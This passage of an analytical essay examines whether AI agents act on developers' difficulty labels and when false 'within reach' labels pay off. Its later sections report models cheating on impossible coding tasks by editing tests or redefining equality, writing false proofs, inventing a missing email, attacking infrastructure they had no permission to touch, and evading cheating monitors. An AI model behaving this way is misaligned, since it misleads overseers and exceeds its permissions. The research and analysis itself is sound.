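He and colleagues propose comparing the accuracy of the shorter half of the attempts at each problem with that of the longer half, then rewarding whichever length did better. If all attempts fail, the two halves tie and length doesn't affect the reward, so this method doesn't teach the model to fail quickly. They report up to 4 percentage points more accuracy than ordinary training on one competition set, and up to 37% fewer tokens than the original model.

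Tuning a model for concise answers can also teach it to stop early. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, trained models to prefer shorter responses whether or not they were correct. Accuracy held up fairly well. Correct responses became 10% to 25% shorter, but most of the reduction in length came from incorrect responses, which had been much longer. Stopping early looks efficient on a test of ordinary problems, where a long attempt has usually gone wrong, but it would be harmful on a problem that needed an unusually long attempt.

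A developer can also control effort while the model runs, without a label or a new reward. Tu and colleagues estimate difficulty at each step from the model's internal state. When the estimate is low, they lower the probability of words that introduce further reflection, so the model finishes sooner. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this shortened answers to one set of competition problems by 16% and raised accuracy from 50.0% to 53.3%. On a set of school-level problems, it shortened answers by 27.5% with almost no change in accuracy. The method mostly prevents wasted effort, and the experiments don't show that it could keep a model working on a problem it was about to abandon.

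Only a developer with control over the model can use these remedies. A company that builds on somebody else's model can write a prompt but usually can't change the training reward, so its agent may still stop earlier than the company would like.

### Letting the agent judge for itself

If an agent could judge difficulty accurately, it would have little use for the developer's labels. Suppose that in the running example the agent's own impression is right 80% of the time, for achievable and hopeless tasks alike. In 1,000 tasks, 240 achievable ones and 140 hopeless ones look achievable to the agent. It persists on these 380 and gains 0.1 per task, more than the 0 it gets under the developer's best labelling policy. The developer gets 0.38 without making any commitment.

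The agent's impression has to be fairly accurate to be useful. Below 70% accuracy, fewer than half of the tasks that look promising are within reach, so the agent should ignore its impression and stop on every task. If only 1% of tasks are within reach, the impression needs to be right 99% of the time.

Recent measurements suggest that reasoning models have some sense of difficulty. Tu and colleagues asked models to rate the hardest problems in a standard mathematics set after each step of reasoning, as 1 (almost solved), 2 (some uncertainty remaining) or 3 (a key insight missing). In four families of models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average rating fell as the reasoning went on. A model can therefore update its view of a problem as it works, which a label at the start of a prompt can't do. But a falling rating isn't necessarily accurate, since a model that was confident in a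 wrong answer would also rate the problem as almost solved.

Su and colleagues studied whether models adapt their effort to difficulty. They had two 1.5-billion-parameter models answer each question ten times, and called a question easy for a model if all ten answers were right and hard if all ten were wrong. Both models adapted to modest differences in difficulty among the easier questions. On the MATH set, for example, one averaged 1,691 tokens on questions easy for both models and 2,833 on questions easy only for itself.

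Answer length stopped rising with difficulty on the hard questions. Both models wrote 800 to 900 fewer tokens on questions they both got wrong than on questions only the weaker model got wrong. Su and colleagues conclude that models sometimes underthink problems beyond their abilities, either because they fail to detect the extra difficulty or because they lack the knowledge to respond to it. A limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer may have hidden part of the difference, since answers to hard questions already averaged between 5,000 and 7,500 tokens.

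Both models are small and now old, and stronger ones may judge difficulty better. Still, this kind of error matters most for long tasks. An agent that can tell a simple exercise from a slightly harder one can save some computation, but the developer's label is most valuable when the agent has to decide whether a problem is very hard or impossible. Mathematicians' anecdotes of models that cite humans' failed attempts suggest that, on famous problems, an agent may also err by repeating the problem's reputation instead of judging its difficulty. The developer may know better because it has seen what the same model did on similar problems.

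## Whether AI systems act on what they are told about difficulty

A developer may know more about a task than its agent does, but this helps only if the agent acts on what the developer says. Commitment matters only if the agent's response also depends on how reliable the developer is. It would make no difference to an agent that ignored every difficulty label, or to one that believed every label and would persist whether or not the developer had bound itself to a rule.

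In the running example, the odds that a task is within reach start at 3 to 7, and the agent persists once they are even, so the label "within reach" has to multiply the odds by at least 7/3, or about 2.3. If the developer applies the label to every achievable task and to a fraction r of the hopeless ones, the label multiplies the odds by 1/r under Bayes' rule, which is enough only if r is at most 3/7.

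### Experiments on difficulty

The most direct experiment would give a model the same task many times, change only a sentence such as "this is easy" or "this problem is unsolved", and record how long the model worked, whether it gave up and whether its answer was right. Such experiments are scarce. The closest is Huang and colleagues' test of "Easy" and "Hard" tags, but they had trained their model to respond to those tags. Some prompts mention difficulty without telling the model how hard the task is. For example, *Think How to Think* (2025) uses a baseline prompt with instructions to think quickly if the model finds the question easy and otherwise to take its time.

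*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) provides some evidence about solvability. It included problems with no solution in a benchmark of elementary school-level reasoning. No model scored above 15% on them, and models often made up a solution. OpenAI's o1 scored about 14%, which rose to 27% with a corrective instruction and to 41% with the instruction and one example of an unsolvable problem. The same steps raised GPT-4.5's score from 13% to 31% and then 58%. Both models are now old, but the results suggest that a prompt can weaken a model's assumption that a problem is solvable without removing it. An agent with that assumption would persist without encouragement, so the only label that could change its behaviour is "out of reach". The starting assumption may be the opposite for famous conjectures, where mathematicians have seen models cite humans' failed attempts.

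Other studies have changed the difficulty itself, or the model's internal representation of it. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, asked 1,854 people and six reasoning models which of two social media posts was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, which made the choice harder, people took about 31% longer and the models' reasoning grew by 51% to 306%. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that models represent difficulty internally, and that pushing this representation towards "easier" makes their answers shorter and more accurate. If telling a model that a task is easy shifted the same representation, it would reduce the model's effort, which is the opposite of what the developer in the running example wants.

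However, the drop in effort that Su and colleagues found on the hardest questions also appears in some much larger models. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorts problems into four levels and counts the tokens models use on failed runs. Between the easiest and hardest levels, the average fell from 101,700 to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper's simplest interpretation is that models give up on individual lines of reasoning sooner on hard problems. But Kimi K2.6's average over all its attempts rose slightly, from 59,200 to 64,100.

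These results fit an agent that works longer as problems get harder, but works less once success seems unlikely. If such an agent were told that a task is easy, it would infer both that it can succeed and that it won't need long. It might start more readily but stop once it had done as much work as an easy task should take. Telling it that the task is achievable but will take a long time would probably sustain more effort, though this would need testing.

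### Extra text shortens reasoning

Any statement about difficulty also lengthens the prompt, and a longer prompt can by itself affect a model's effort. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, first alone and then after a long passage of Shakespeare. All five reasoned less when the problems followed the passage.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after the passage | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after the passage |
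|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 74.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | 82.8% | 80.3% |

The models didn't seem confused. Rodionov and colleagues examined one closely, and its reasoning contained only brief remarks that the passage was irrelevant. It reached its first candidate answer about 12% sooner, but the reasoning after that shrank by 36%, so most of the lost reasoning was checking. The researchers then removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no extra text in the prompt, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of extra text. In a further test on two models, accuracy fell mainly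 on medium and hard problems.

This is a practical problem for a developer that wants an agent to know its disclosure policy. The obvious way is to put the policy in the prompt, along with the base rates and perhaps the auditor's last report. But a few hundred tokens of distracting Shakespeare shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on a set of easier problems. A relevant policy might not have the same effect, but the explanation that makes a hopeful label believable could cancel some of the effort the label was meant to produce.

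Researchers who compare a prompt that has a difficulty label with one that has none may mistake the effect of extra text for the effect of the label's message. A better control would be a prompt with a neutral sentence of the same length in place of the label.

### Confident wording and high stakes

Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what a user believes, offers more evidence about how models treat unsupported statements. These experiments mostly concern claims about a question's answer, so they apply to difficulty labels only by analogy.

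Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 models about 42,000 factual questions, adding a right or wrong opinion worded in 21 ways. The most damaging wording presented the opinion as shared by the user and the model: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When the opinion was wrong, this wording lowered average accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. Opinions that the user wasn't very sure of had the least influence.

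A developer could write "we are very sure this is within reach" on every task, however hard, so a careful agent would ignore it. But if confident difficulty labels sway models as confident answers do, a developer can influence them without committing to tell the truth.

Stakes and pressure made much less difference. Telling a model that its answer was for a very important project, instead of saying that the user was just curious, changed accuracy by at most 4 points. Asking it not to disappoint the user with a wrong answer, instead of saying that it needn't be accurate, changed accuracy by at most 2 points. But the answers were only a word or a short phrase, so extra effort had little room to help. Tone may matter more in longer work. *Trust Over Fear* (2026) compares trust-based and fear-based system prompts for agents that debug software. It suggests that trust shifts the agents towards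 exploration, with agents reporting fewer surface problems but finding deeper hidden ones.

### Telling a model how reliable the speaker is

A sharper test is to tell the model how often a source is right and see whether its response changes by the correct amount. Suppose a predictor picks the right answer to a four-option question with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. It names any given option with probability r if that option is right and (1 − r)/3 if it is wrong. Its prediction should therefore multiply the odds on the option it names by

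3r/(1 − r)

At r = 25%, the predictor does no better than chance, and the factor is 1. Below 25%, its prediction is evidence against the predicted option.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave this description of a predictor to small versions of Gemma and Qwen. They used 200 questions for each model, sampled 200 answers to each question at each stated accuracy, and compared these with the answers the model gave without a prediction. The table converts their average changes in log-odds into the factors by which the odds changed.

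| Stated accuracy of the predictor | Correct factor | Gemma's factor | Qwen's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| 75% | 9 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54 |

Qwen adjusted the odds by almost exactly the right amount when a predictor had 95% accuracy, but it also multiplied them by about 15 when the predictor was only guessing. Gemma hardly distinguished between the two predictors. Raising a predictor's accuracy from 5% to 95% should make its prediction about 360 times as strong, but it made the prediction only 4.3 times as strong for Qwen and 1.5 times as strong for Gemma.

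If an agent responded to difficulty labels this way, commitment would not matter to the developer in the running example. Even for a worthless source, both models' factors are well above the 2.3 that the agent needs to persist. The developer could announce that it labels every task "within reach", and the agent would still persist on all of them and lose 0.4 per task on average.

The same models could reject a suggestion when the wording was plain. When told that a professor thought the answer was *not* a particular option, Qwen lowered its odds on that option by a factor of about 22, and Gemma by about 4.5. A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds, but only by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 7 or more for one from the user's dog. The models may respond more to a description of the speaker's intentions than to a percentage. That would favour a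 promise of honesty over the 3/7 rule, which an agent can use only if it reasons correctly about a rate.

Guo and colleagues also show how training could produce this kind of credulity. They trained a very small model to answer invented questions with hints from two sources, one that carried no information and one that was right about 47.5% of the time. They then rewarded it equally for following either. Afterwards the model gave substantial weight to the uninformative source, though more to the informative one. They don't claim that Gemma and Qwen came to behave as they do in this way, but the experiment supports the earlier worry that an agent rewarded for acting on its learned labels, whatever the outcome, can learn to follow them without learning how reliable they are.

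### Larger models

The Gemma and Qwen models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger models may weigh evidence better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured the correlation between models' updates and those implied by Bayes' theorem in five model families. The correlation tended to be higher for larger models and for those with better benchmark scores. However, a model's updates can correlate highly with the Bayesian ones even if the model gives every piece of evidence too much weight.

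Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four recent models, two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) and two from OpenAI (the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6). For each model, they took multiple-choice questions it answered correctly and added a claim that a plausible wrong answer was right. When they also told the model what percentage of earlier questions the source of the claim had answered correctly, the model followed the false claim more often as that percentage rose. A source's stated reliability therefore affects these models' answers, though this doesn't show whether it affects them as much as Bayes' rule requires.

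The models seem to treat such claims as information rather than just trying to please the user, and a developer's commitment to tell them the truth depends on their doing so. Telling a model that only an independent grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference to how much the user's false belief swayed it. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

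Models differ greatly in how often they adopt suggestions. In a comparison where half of the suggestions were correct, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time, while Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time. If difficulty labels worked similarly, a developer's credibility would raise the rate at which Sonnet 5 follows them by 20 percentage points, but Opus 5's rate by only 6. Sonnet 5 would follow most labels even from a developer with no special credibility, and Opus 5 would ignore most labels even from a credible one.

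One result complicates the proposal that software should fill in a difficulty field. Models found an answer particularly persuasive when it came from a lookup tool they had called themselves, but a user's claim that the tool had returned an answer persuaded most of them nearly as much. A developer, or anyone else who writes to the agent, might therefore be able to persuade it about a task's difficulty just by claiming to have a measured pass rate.

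It may also be hard to make an agent sceptical of false labels without making it ignore true ones. When Shapira and colleagues used system prompts to warn models against deferring to users, the models deferred less but also became less willing to accept answers from reliable sources. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 across the four recent models. In open-weight models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the effect of corrections from reliable sources. A developer that trained its agent to resist users who call every task easy would need to check that the agent still listened to the developer.

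### Learning from false labels within one context

In these experiments, the model reads a sentence about the source's record. An agent on a long assignment could instead learn the record from experience, because it might meet several labelled tasks in one context and see how they turned out. Bayes' rule gives the rate at which it should then lose trust.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that its developer is careful and labels 30% of hopeless tasks "within reach", and 10% sure that the developer is careless and gives every task that label. The mislabelling rate it expects is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 37%, which is below the threshold of 3/7, so it follows the label. Now it learns that a task labelled "within reach" was hopeless. A careless developer was more likely to produce that label, so the probability that the developer is careful falls to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.1), or 73%. The expected mislabelling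 rate rises to 49%, which is above the threshold, so the agent should stop following the label after this one case.

Suppose a model doesn't know whether its developer labels tasks carefully or calls every task achievable. The model would learn nothing from a hopeful label on an achievable task, because both kinds of developer would use that label. A hopeless task labelled "out of reach" would prove that the developer was careful, while a hopeless task with a hopeful label would be evidence of the opposite. An experiment could check whether the model's persistence drops after a hopeful label on a hopeless task, stays the same after a hopeful label on an achievable one, and recovers after a hopeless task is labelled "out of reach". The model would have to know that a task it failed was really hopeless, since it can also fail achievable tasks.

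### Suspicion that a task is a test

A model may also doubt a label because it suspects the whole task is artificial. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental OpenAI training run.

To see what such suspicion could do to a label, suppose an agent thinks that 20.6% of its prompts are tests that always say "within reach", and that the developer tells the truth on the rest. The agent can still use the label in the running example, but it should ignore it once fewer than about 17% of tasks are within reach. (The reported figure measures how often a model showed awareness, which is different from the share of prompts it believes are tests, so the calculation is only an illustration.)

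Recognising an experiment can change a model's behaviour in other ways. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B versions of a classic psychology experiment in which people choose differently between a sure option and a gamble depending on whether the wording stresses gains or losses. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the effect was close to zero because the model almost always chose the sure option under both wordings. The effect appeared when the prompt named the experiment. The results don't show whether the model was acting out what it knew about such experiments or responding to being tested. Experiments on difficulty labels could have the same problem, because a model that recognises a test of persistence may persist for that reason.

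### How people respond to partial commitment

Economists have run a much cleaner test of commitment with people. Fréchette and colleagues recruited 384 undergraduates at New York University and assigned each the role of sender or receiver. The computer drew a ball from an urn that held one red and two blue balls. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. This setup is almost the same as the running example, except that "red" replaces "within reach" and the prior is 1/3 instead of 0.3.

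Each round had three stages:

1. The sender chose a rule that gave the probability of each message for each colour. The receiver could see this rule.
2. The sender learned the colour and could privately change what the rule said about it. (This stage was absent under full commitment.)
3. The receiver chose a guess for each message it might get. The message came from the public rule with probability ρ and otherwise from the private revision.

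The researchers set ρ at 0.2, 0.8 or 1. In half of the treatments the sender could send any message. In the other half a message that named a colour had to be true, but the sender could stay silent. Each person played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten. The main outcome was the correlation between the ball's colour and the receiver's guess, which is 1 if the message reveals everything and 0 if it reveals nothing. The theory predicts:

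| Probability that the public rule applies (ρ) | Correlation if the sender can lie | Correlation if the sender can only tell the truth or stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

More commitment should therefore make communication more informative when lying is possible and less informative when it isn't. People's behaviour shifted in the predicted direction in both cases.

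The clearest evidence comes from comparing the same senders before and after they learned the colour. With ρ at 0.8 and lying allowed, their public rules would have produced a correlation of 0.43 with a receiver who reasoned perfectly, and their private revisions 0.02. People in the developer's position abandoned honesty almost entirely once they saw the facts, as expected under the theory of cheap talk. With lying impossible, the revisions would have produced the higher correlation, 0.99 compared with 0.83 for the public rules.

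The theory predicted the directions of the effects better than their sizes. If senders had followed the theory's strategy, the public rule would have scored about 0.60 instead of 0.43 with lying allowed, and about 0.71 instead of 0.83 with lying impossible. Under full commitment the two kinds of treatment should have been equally informative, but people conveyed more when they couldn't lie. Fréchette and colleagues attribute this to commitment-blind senders, who behave as though nothing bound them. Such senders call every ball red if they can lie and reveal every red ball if they can't, which pushes the results in the observed directions.

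The receivers are the better comparison for whether an agent discounts an unreliable source. As ρ rose, they responded more strongly to the public rule. Many of them didn't follow Bayes' rule, but their behaviour was systematic and they responded more to messages that carried more information. Gemma's responses varied much less with stated accuracy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the receivers saw the result of every round and had 15 practice rounds, while the models had only a sentence about the predictor. Even with experience, though, people may remain too trusting. In earlier cheap-talk experiments that Fréchette and colleagues review, receivers trusted senders more than they should have.

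## What a false label gains and costs the developer

In the running example, the developer gains 1 from every run, even on a hopeless task, and this is the only reason its labels need a commitment. But a real developer also has to deal with whatever a hopeless run produces. If calling a hopeless task "within reach" usually does the developer more harm than good, the developer has little temptation to do so, and a weak commitment may be enough.

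### What a run on a hopeless task brings in

The developer can gain from a false label when its estimate of difficulty is wrong. Let q be the chance that the agent solves a task the developer thought was out of reach, V the value of the solution, and c the value of the extra computation. Leaving aside any other losses, the attempt is worth qV − c on average, which is 1 in the running example.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a rare measurement of something like q. OpenAI selected the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a software vulnerability to obtain a secret string called a flag. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra obtained the flag legitimately 1.3% of the time. At that rate, a solution has to be worth more than the cost of about 77 runs to justify the computation. A proof of a famous conjecture might be worth that much,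 but a routine bug fix wouldn't be. Some of the selected problems may be impossible, so the success rate on the solvable ones could be higher.

Wasted computation is the easiest loss to measure. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) finds that agents that carry on with infeasible tasks use two to five times as many tokens as they would by stopping early. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model sometimes retried a failed action hundreds of times in training, despite growing evidence that the action couldn't succeed. *Reward Hacking*, a page of third-party notes on that card, describes 847 consecutive attempts to use a broken command-line tool. A developer can limit this waste by capping the length of a run, but the agent can still return a false result.

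### Coding tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models return false results on programming tasks that they can't complete as described. It altered the unit tests, the small programs that check a solution, so that they contradicted the task's written description. The "one-off" version changed the expected result of one test. The "conflicting" version kept the original test and added another that required a different result. The models were told to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so they could pass only by cheating.

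On 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench, it cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off versions. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

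GPT-5 cheated this often even though the instructions told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, that warning cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% under looser instructions to 1%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 from over 85% to 33%. It had no statistically significant effect on how well models did on the ordinary versions of these tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the warning lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting models end a run by flagging the task for a human worked better there, lowering GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less.

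Zhong and colleagues also let models resubmit after a failure, which raised their average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and their cheating rate on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%. In a batch of 300 achievable and 700 hopeless tasks, that would mean 9 more solutions and 35 more false results, or about four additional false results for each extra solution. Some of the extra solutions may not be genuine, because the researchers found cheating on the ordinary tasks too.

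Anthropic runs a similar coding test with and without instructions that discourage cheating. Its card shows the results in charts, and *Reward Hacking* uses them to give cheating rates for Mythos Preview of 37.5% without the instructions and 20% with them. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45% of the time without them and 37.5% with them. In another test, the model is given an impossible on-screen task, such as forwarding an email that doesn't exist. It should go back to the user, but it sometimes writes the missing email itself and forwards that. Mythos Preview took shortcuts of this kind in 13.3% of runs with neutral instructions and 3.8% with instructions against them.

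In the ExploitGym test, OpenAI placed a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum effort and without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's rate as 48%. OpenAI warns that Astra's result doesn't establish that it would respect every boundary. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cyber challenges in which earlier attempts had failed. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

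A false result can do far more harm than wasting a reader's time. According to OpenAI, difficult ExploitGym problems were central to the July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Proofs of false statements

In mathematics, a false result is often a convincing proof with an error in it. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, used a model to turn problems from 2025 competitions into plausible but false statements. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined or discarded them. Ten models tried to prove the 504 statements that remained. GPT-5 did best, but returned a supposed proof for 29% of them, while DeepSeek-V3.1 returned one for 70%. A language model classified the answers and agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample.

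Most models were more easily fooled on problems they couldn't solve. On the proof-style problems, GPT-5 claimed to prove the false version 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it couldn't. This matters because a developer would use false labels on the problems it thinks its agent can't solve. The pattern may not extend to code, where Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks.

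Telling models to check the statement before trying to prove it reduced the rate of false proofs but didn't eliminate them. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved the most, by 34 percentage points. The gains came mainly from models proving a corrected statement without pointing out the mistake, which Petrov and colleagues count as a success. In a similar test described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the platform MathArena gives such answers less credit than those that say the statement is false.

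Long attempts may also lead to more false proofs. When Petrov and colleagues made a false theorem look like one the model had proposed itself, the rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 points. An agent working on a conjecture proposes many intermediate claims and then tries to prove them, so it has many chances to write a false proof of its own claim.

BrokenMath tests models on false statements, but a developer's hopeless tasks will usually be problems that are too hard, so it gives only a rough idea of how often a false label would produce a flawed proof. Petrov and colleagues cite earlier work in which models also often produced convincing but flawed proofs of true statements. They also say that expert mathematicians have to find the errors by hand. Experts can miss them at first, as OpenAI's change of mind about problem 2 of First Proof suggests.

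### Models that notice the flaw

A model may return a false result even after it has found that the task is impossible. In *System card*, a post on a forum about machine learning and theorem proving, Taucher (2025) quotes an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. The model concluded in its private reasoning that a theorem couldn't be true, then produced a solution that looked reasonable.

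Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems, each in a valid and an impossible version. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those replies, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still reported the original as "solved". A careful reader would catch this, but software that read only the status would not. The researchers later replaced the answer "cannot solve" with "flawed" for four models and asked them to explain the defect. Three of the four then rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. A developer who invites an agent to object can therefore end up with fewer valid problems solved.

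Asking separately whether a task is feasible may avoid this problem. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that three models accepted beam designs loaded 10% to 30% beyond the point of collapse, even though they calculated the limit precisely when asked for it separately. When asked only whether a design was feasible, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible new design without rejecting any possible ones. Both had accepted some of the same impossible designs when asked for a full answer.

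An agent that finds such a flaw also learns that the developer's "within reach" label was wrong. As the earlier example of learning within one context showed, one such case can be enough to make an agent stop following the label. The agent stops believing the developer right away, even if no auditor or later model discovers the falsehood.

### When a false label stops paying

In the running example, suppose a persisting agent returns a false result on a share f of out-of-reach tasks, and each false result reduces the developer's payoff by k. Persistence is then worth 1 − fk to the developer on an out-of-reach task and still worth 1 on an achievable one.

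If fk is greater than 1, the developer loses when the agent persists on a hopeless task, so both want the agent to stop. Suppose the agent believes the labels. On a hopeless task, the developer gets 0 by telling the truth and less than 0 by saying "within reach". On an achievable task, it gets 1 by telling the truth and 0 by lying. It therefore tells the truth, and the agent is right to believe it. The developer averages 0.3 per task without promising anything. Commitment couldn't improve on this, because mislabelling a fraction r of the hopeless tasks would bring the average to 0.3 + 0.7r(1 − fk), which falls as r rises.

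| fk | Value to the developer of persistence on a hopeless task | Payoff per task with no commitment | Payoff from a promise of full truth | Best payoff with full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When fk is 0.9, the developer still needs a commitment, but a weak one is enough. The developer gives up only 0.07 per task by telling the truth, so a small penalty would deter it from lying. In the earlier reputation calculation, the lowest discount factor that sustains a promise of full truth falls from 0.7 to 0.19. The gain from abandoning the 3/7 rule once a model's weights are frozen falls from 0.4 per task to 0.04.

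The agent can still follow the labels if false ones benefit the developer on some tasks. Suppose false labels benefit the developer on 60% of hopeless tasks, and the agent can't tell which ones. A rule of always telling the truth then has to bind the developer only 29% of the time for the agent to follow the labels, instead of 57%. If false labels benefit the developer on 3/7 of hopeless tasks or fewer, the developer needs no rule, as in the earlier case where the developer pays for the computation.

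The experiments give some idea of how large k would have to be. In this table, k is a multiple of what the run would be worth to the developer without a false result.

| Test | Model | Rate of false results or cheating (f) | Cost above which a false label doesn't pay (k = 1/f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, looser instructions | GPT-5 | 92% | 1.1 |
| Conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, with warning | GPT-5 | 1% | 100 |
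| Conflicting SWE-bench tasks, with warning | GPT-5 | 54% | 1.9 |
| Conflicting SWE-bench tasks, with warning and a way out | GPT-5 | 9% | 11 |
| Proofs of false statements | GPT-5 | 29% | 3.4 |
| Anthropic's impossible coding tasks, no instructions against cheating | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 2.7 |
| Impossible mechanics problems | Three recent models | 13% | 7.5 |
| Hardest ExploitGym problems | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 1.8 |
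| Hardest ExploitGym problems | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | No such cost |

None of these experiments used a difficulty label. Falsely labeling a task "within reach" might increase f, much as the looser instructions did for GPT-5. The value of k also depends heavily on the task. For a minor problem, where a run is worth little, k could easily exceed 3.4 if an expert needs a week to find the error in a false proof. That week may matter very little to a developer that would pay for thousands of failed runs to get one proof of a famous conjecture.

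### Checking and better models can bring the conflict back

The developer can reduce the harm from false results by catching them before anybody relies on them. Zhong and colleagues had language models check records of runs for cheating. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. If a monitor caught 65% of GPT-5's false results on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the share of tasks with an undetected false result would fall from 54% to 19%. The harm from each undetected result would then have to be 5.3 instead of 1.9 to cancel out the benefit of a false label. Hiding the tests from the models reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also made them worse at the ordinary tasks.

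Formal proof checking lowers k much further. If the agent writes its proof in a language such as Lean, a program can verify every step and reject a flawed proof with little effort. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but this is usually much less work than checking a long proof. With k close to 0, the developer loses only computation and the agent's later trust by giving a false label. The developer again wants the agent to persist on every task, so it needs a commitment to truthful labels for the agent to believe them.

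More honest models have the same effect because they lower f. A developer whose agent never returns a false result has more to gain from misleading it than one whose agent often cheats. Current models probably haven't reached that point on most tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

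The developer's own training also affects f. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model that learned to cheat after being trained on many tasks where cheating could earn the reward. Training an agent on hopeless tasks labelled "within reach" could have a similar effect, because only runs that fooled the check would earn a reward for success.

Only the developer's own losses count towards k. If its customers bear the consequences of false results, a false label may still benefit the developer even when it does more harm than good overall. A developer could take on those losses by agreeing to compensate anyone who relied on a false result from its agent. In the running example, raising fk from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the payoff of a developer without commitment from 0 to 0.3, provided the agent knows about the change. Such an agreement would also be easier to enforce than a promise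 about prompts, because outsiders can find an error in a published proof without seeing what the developer told the agent.
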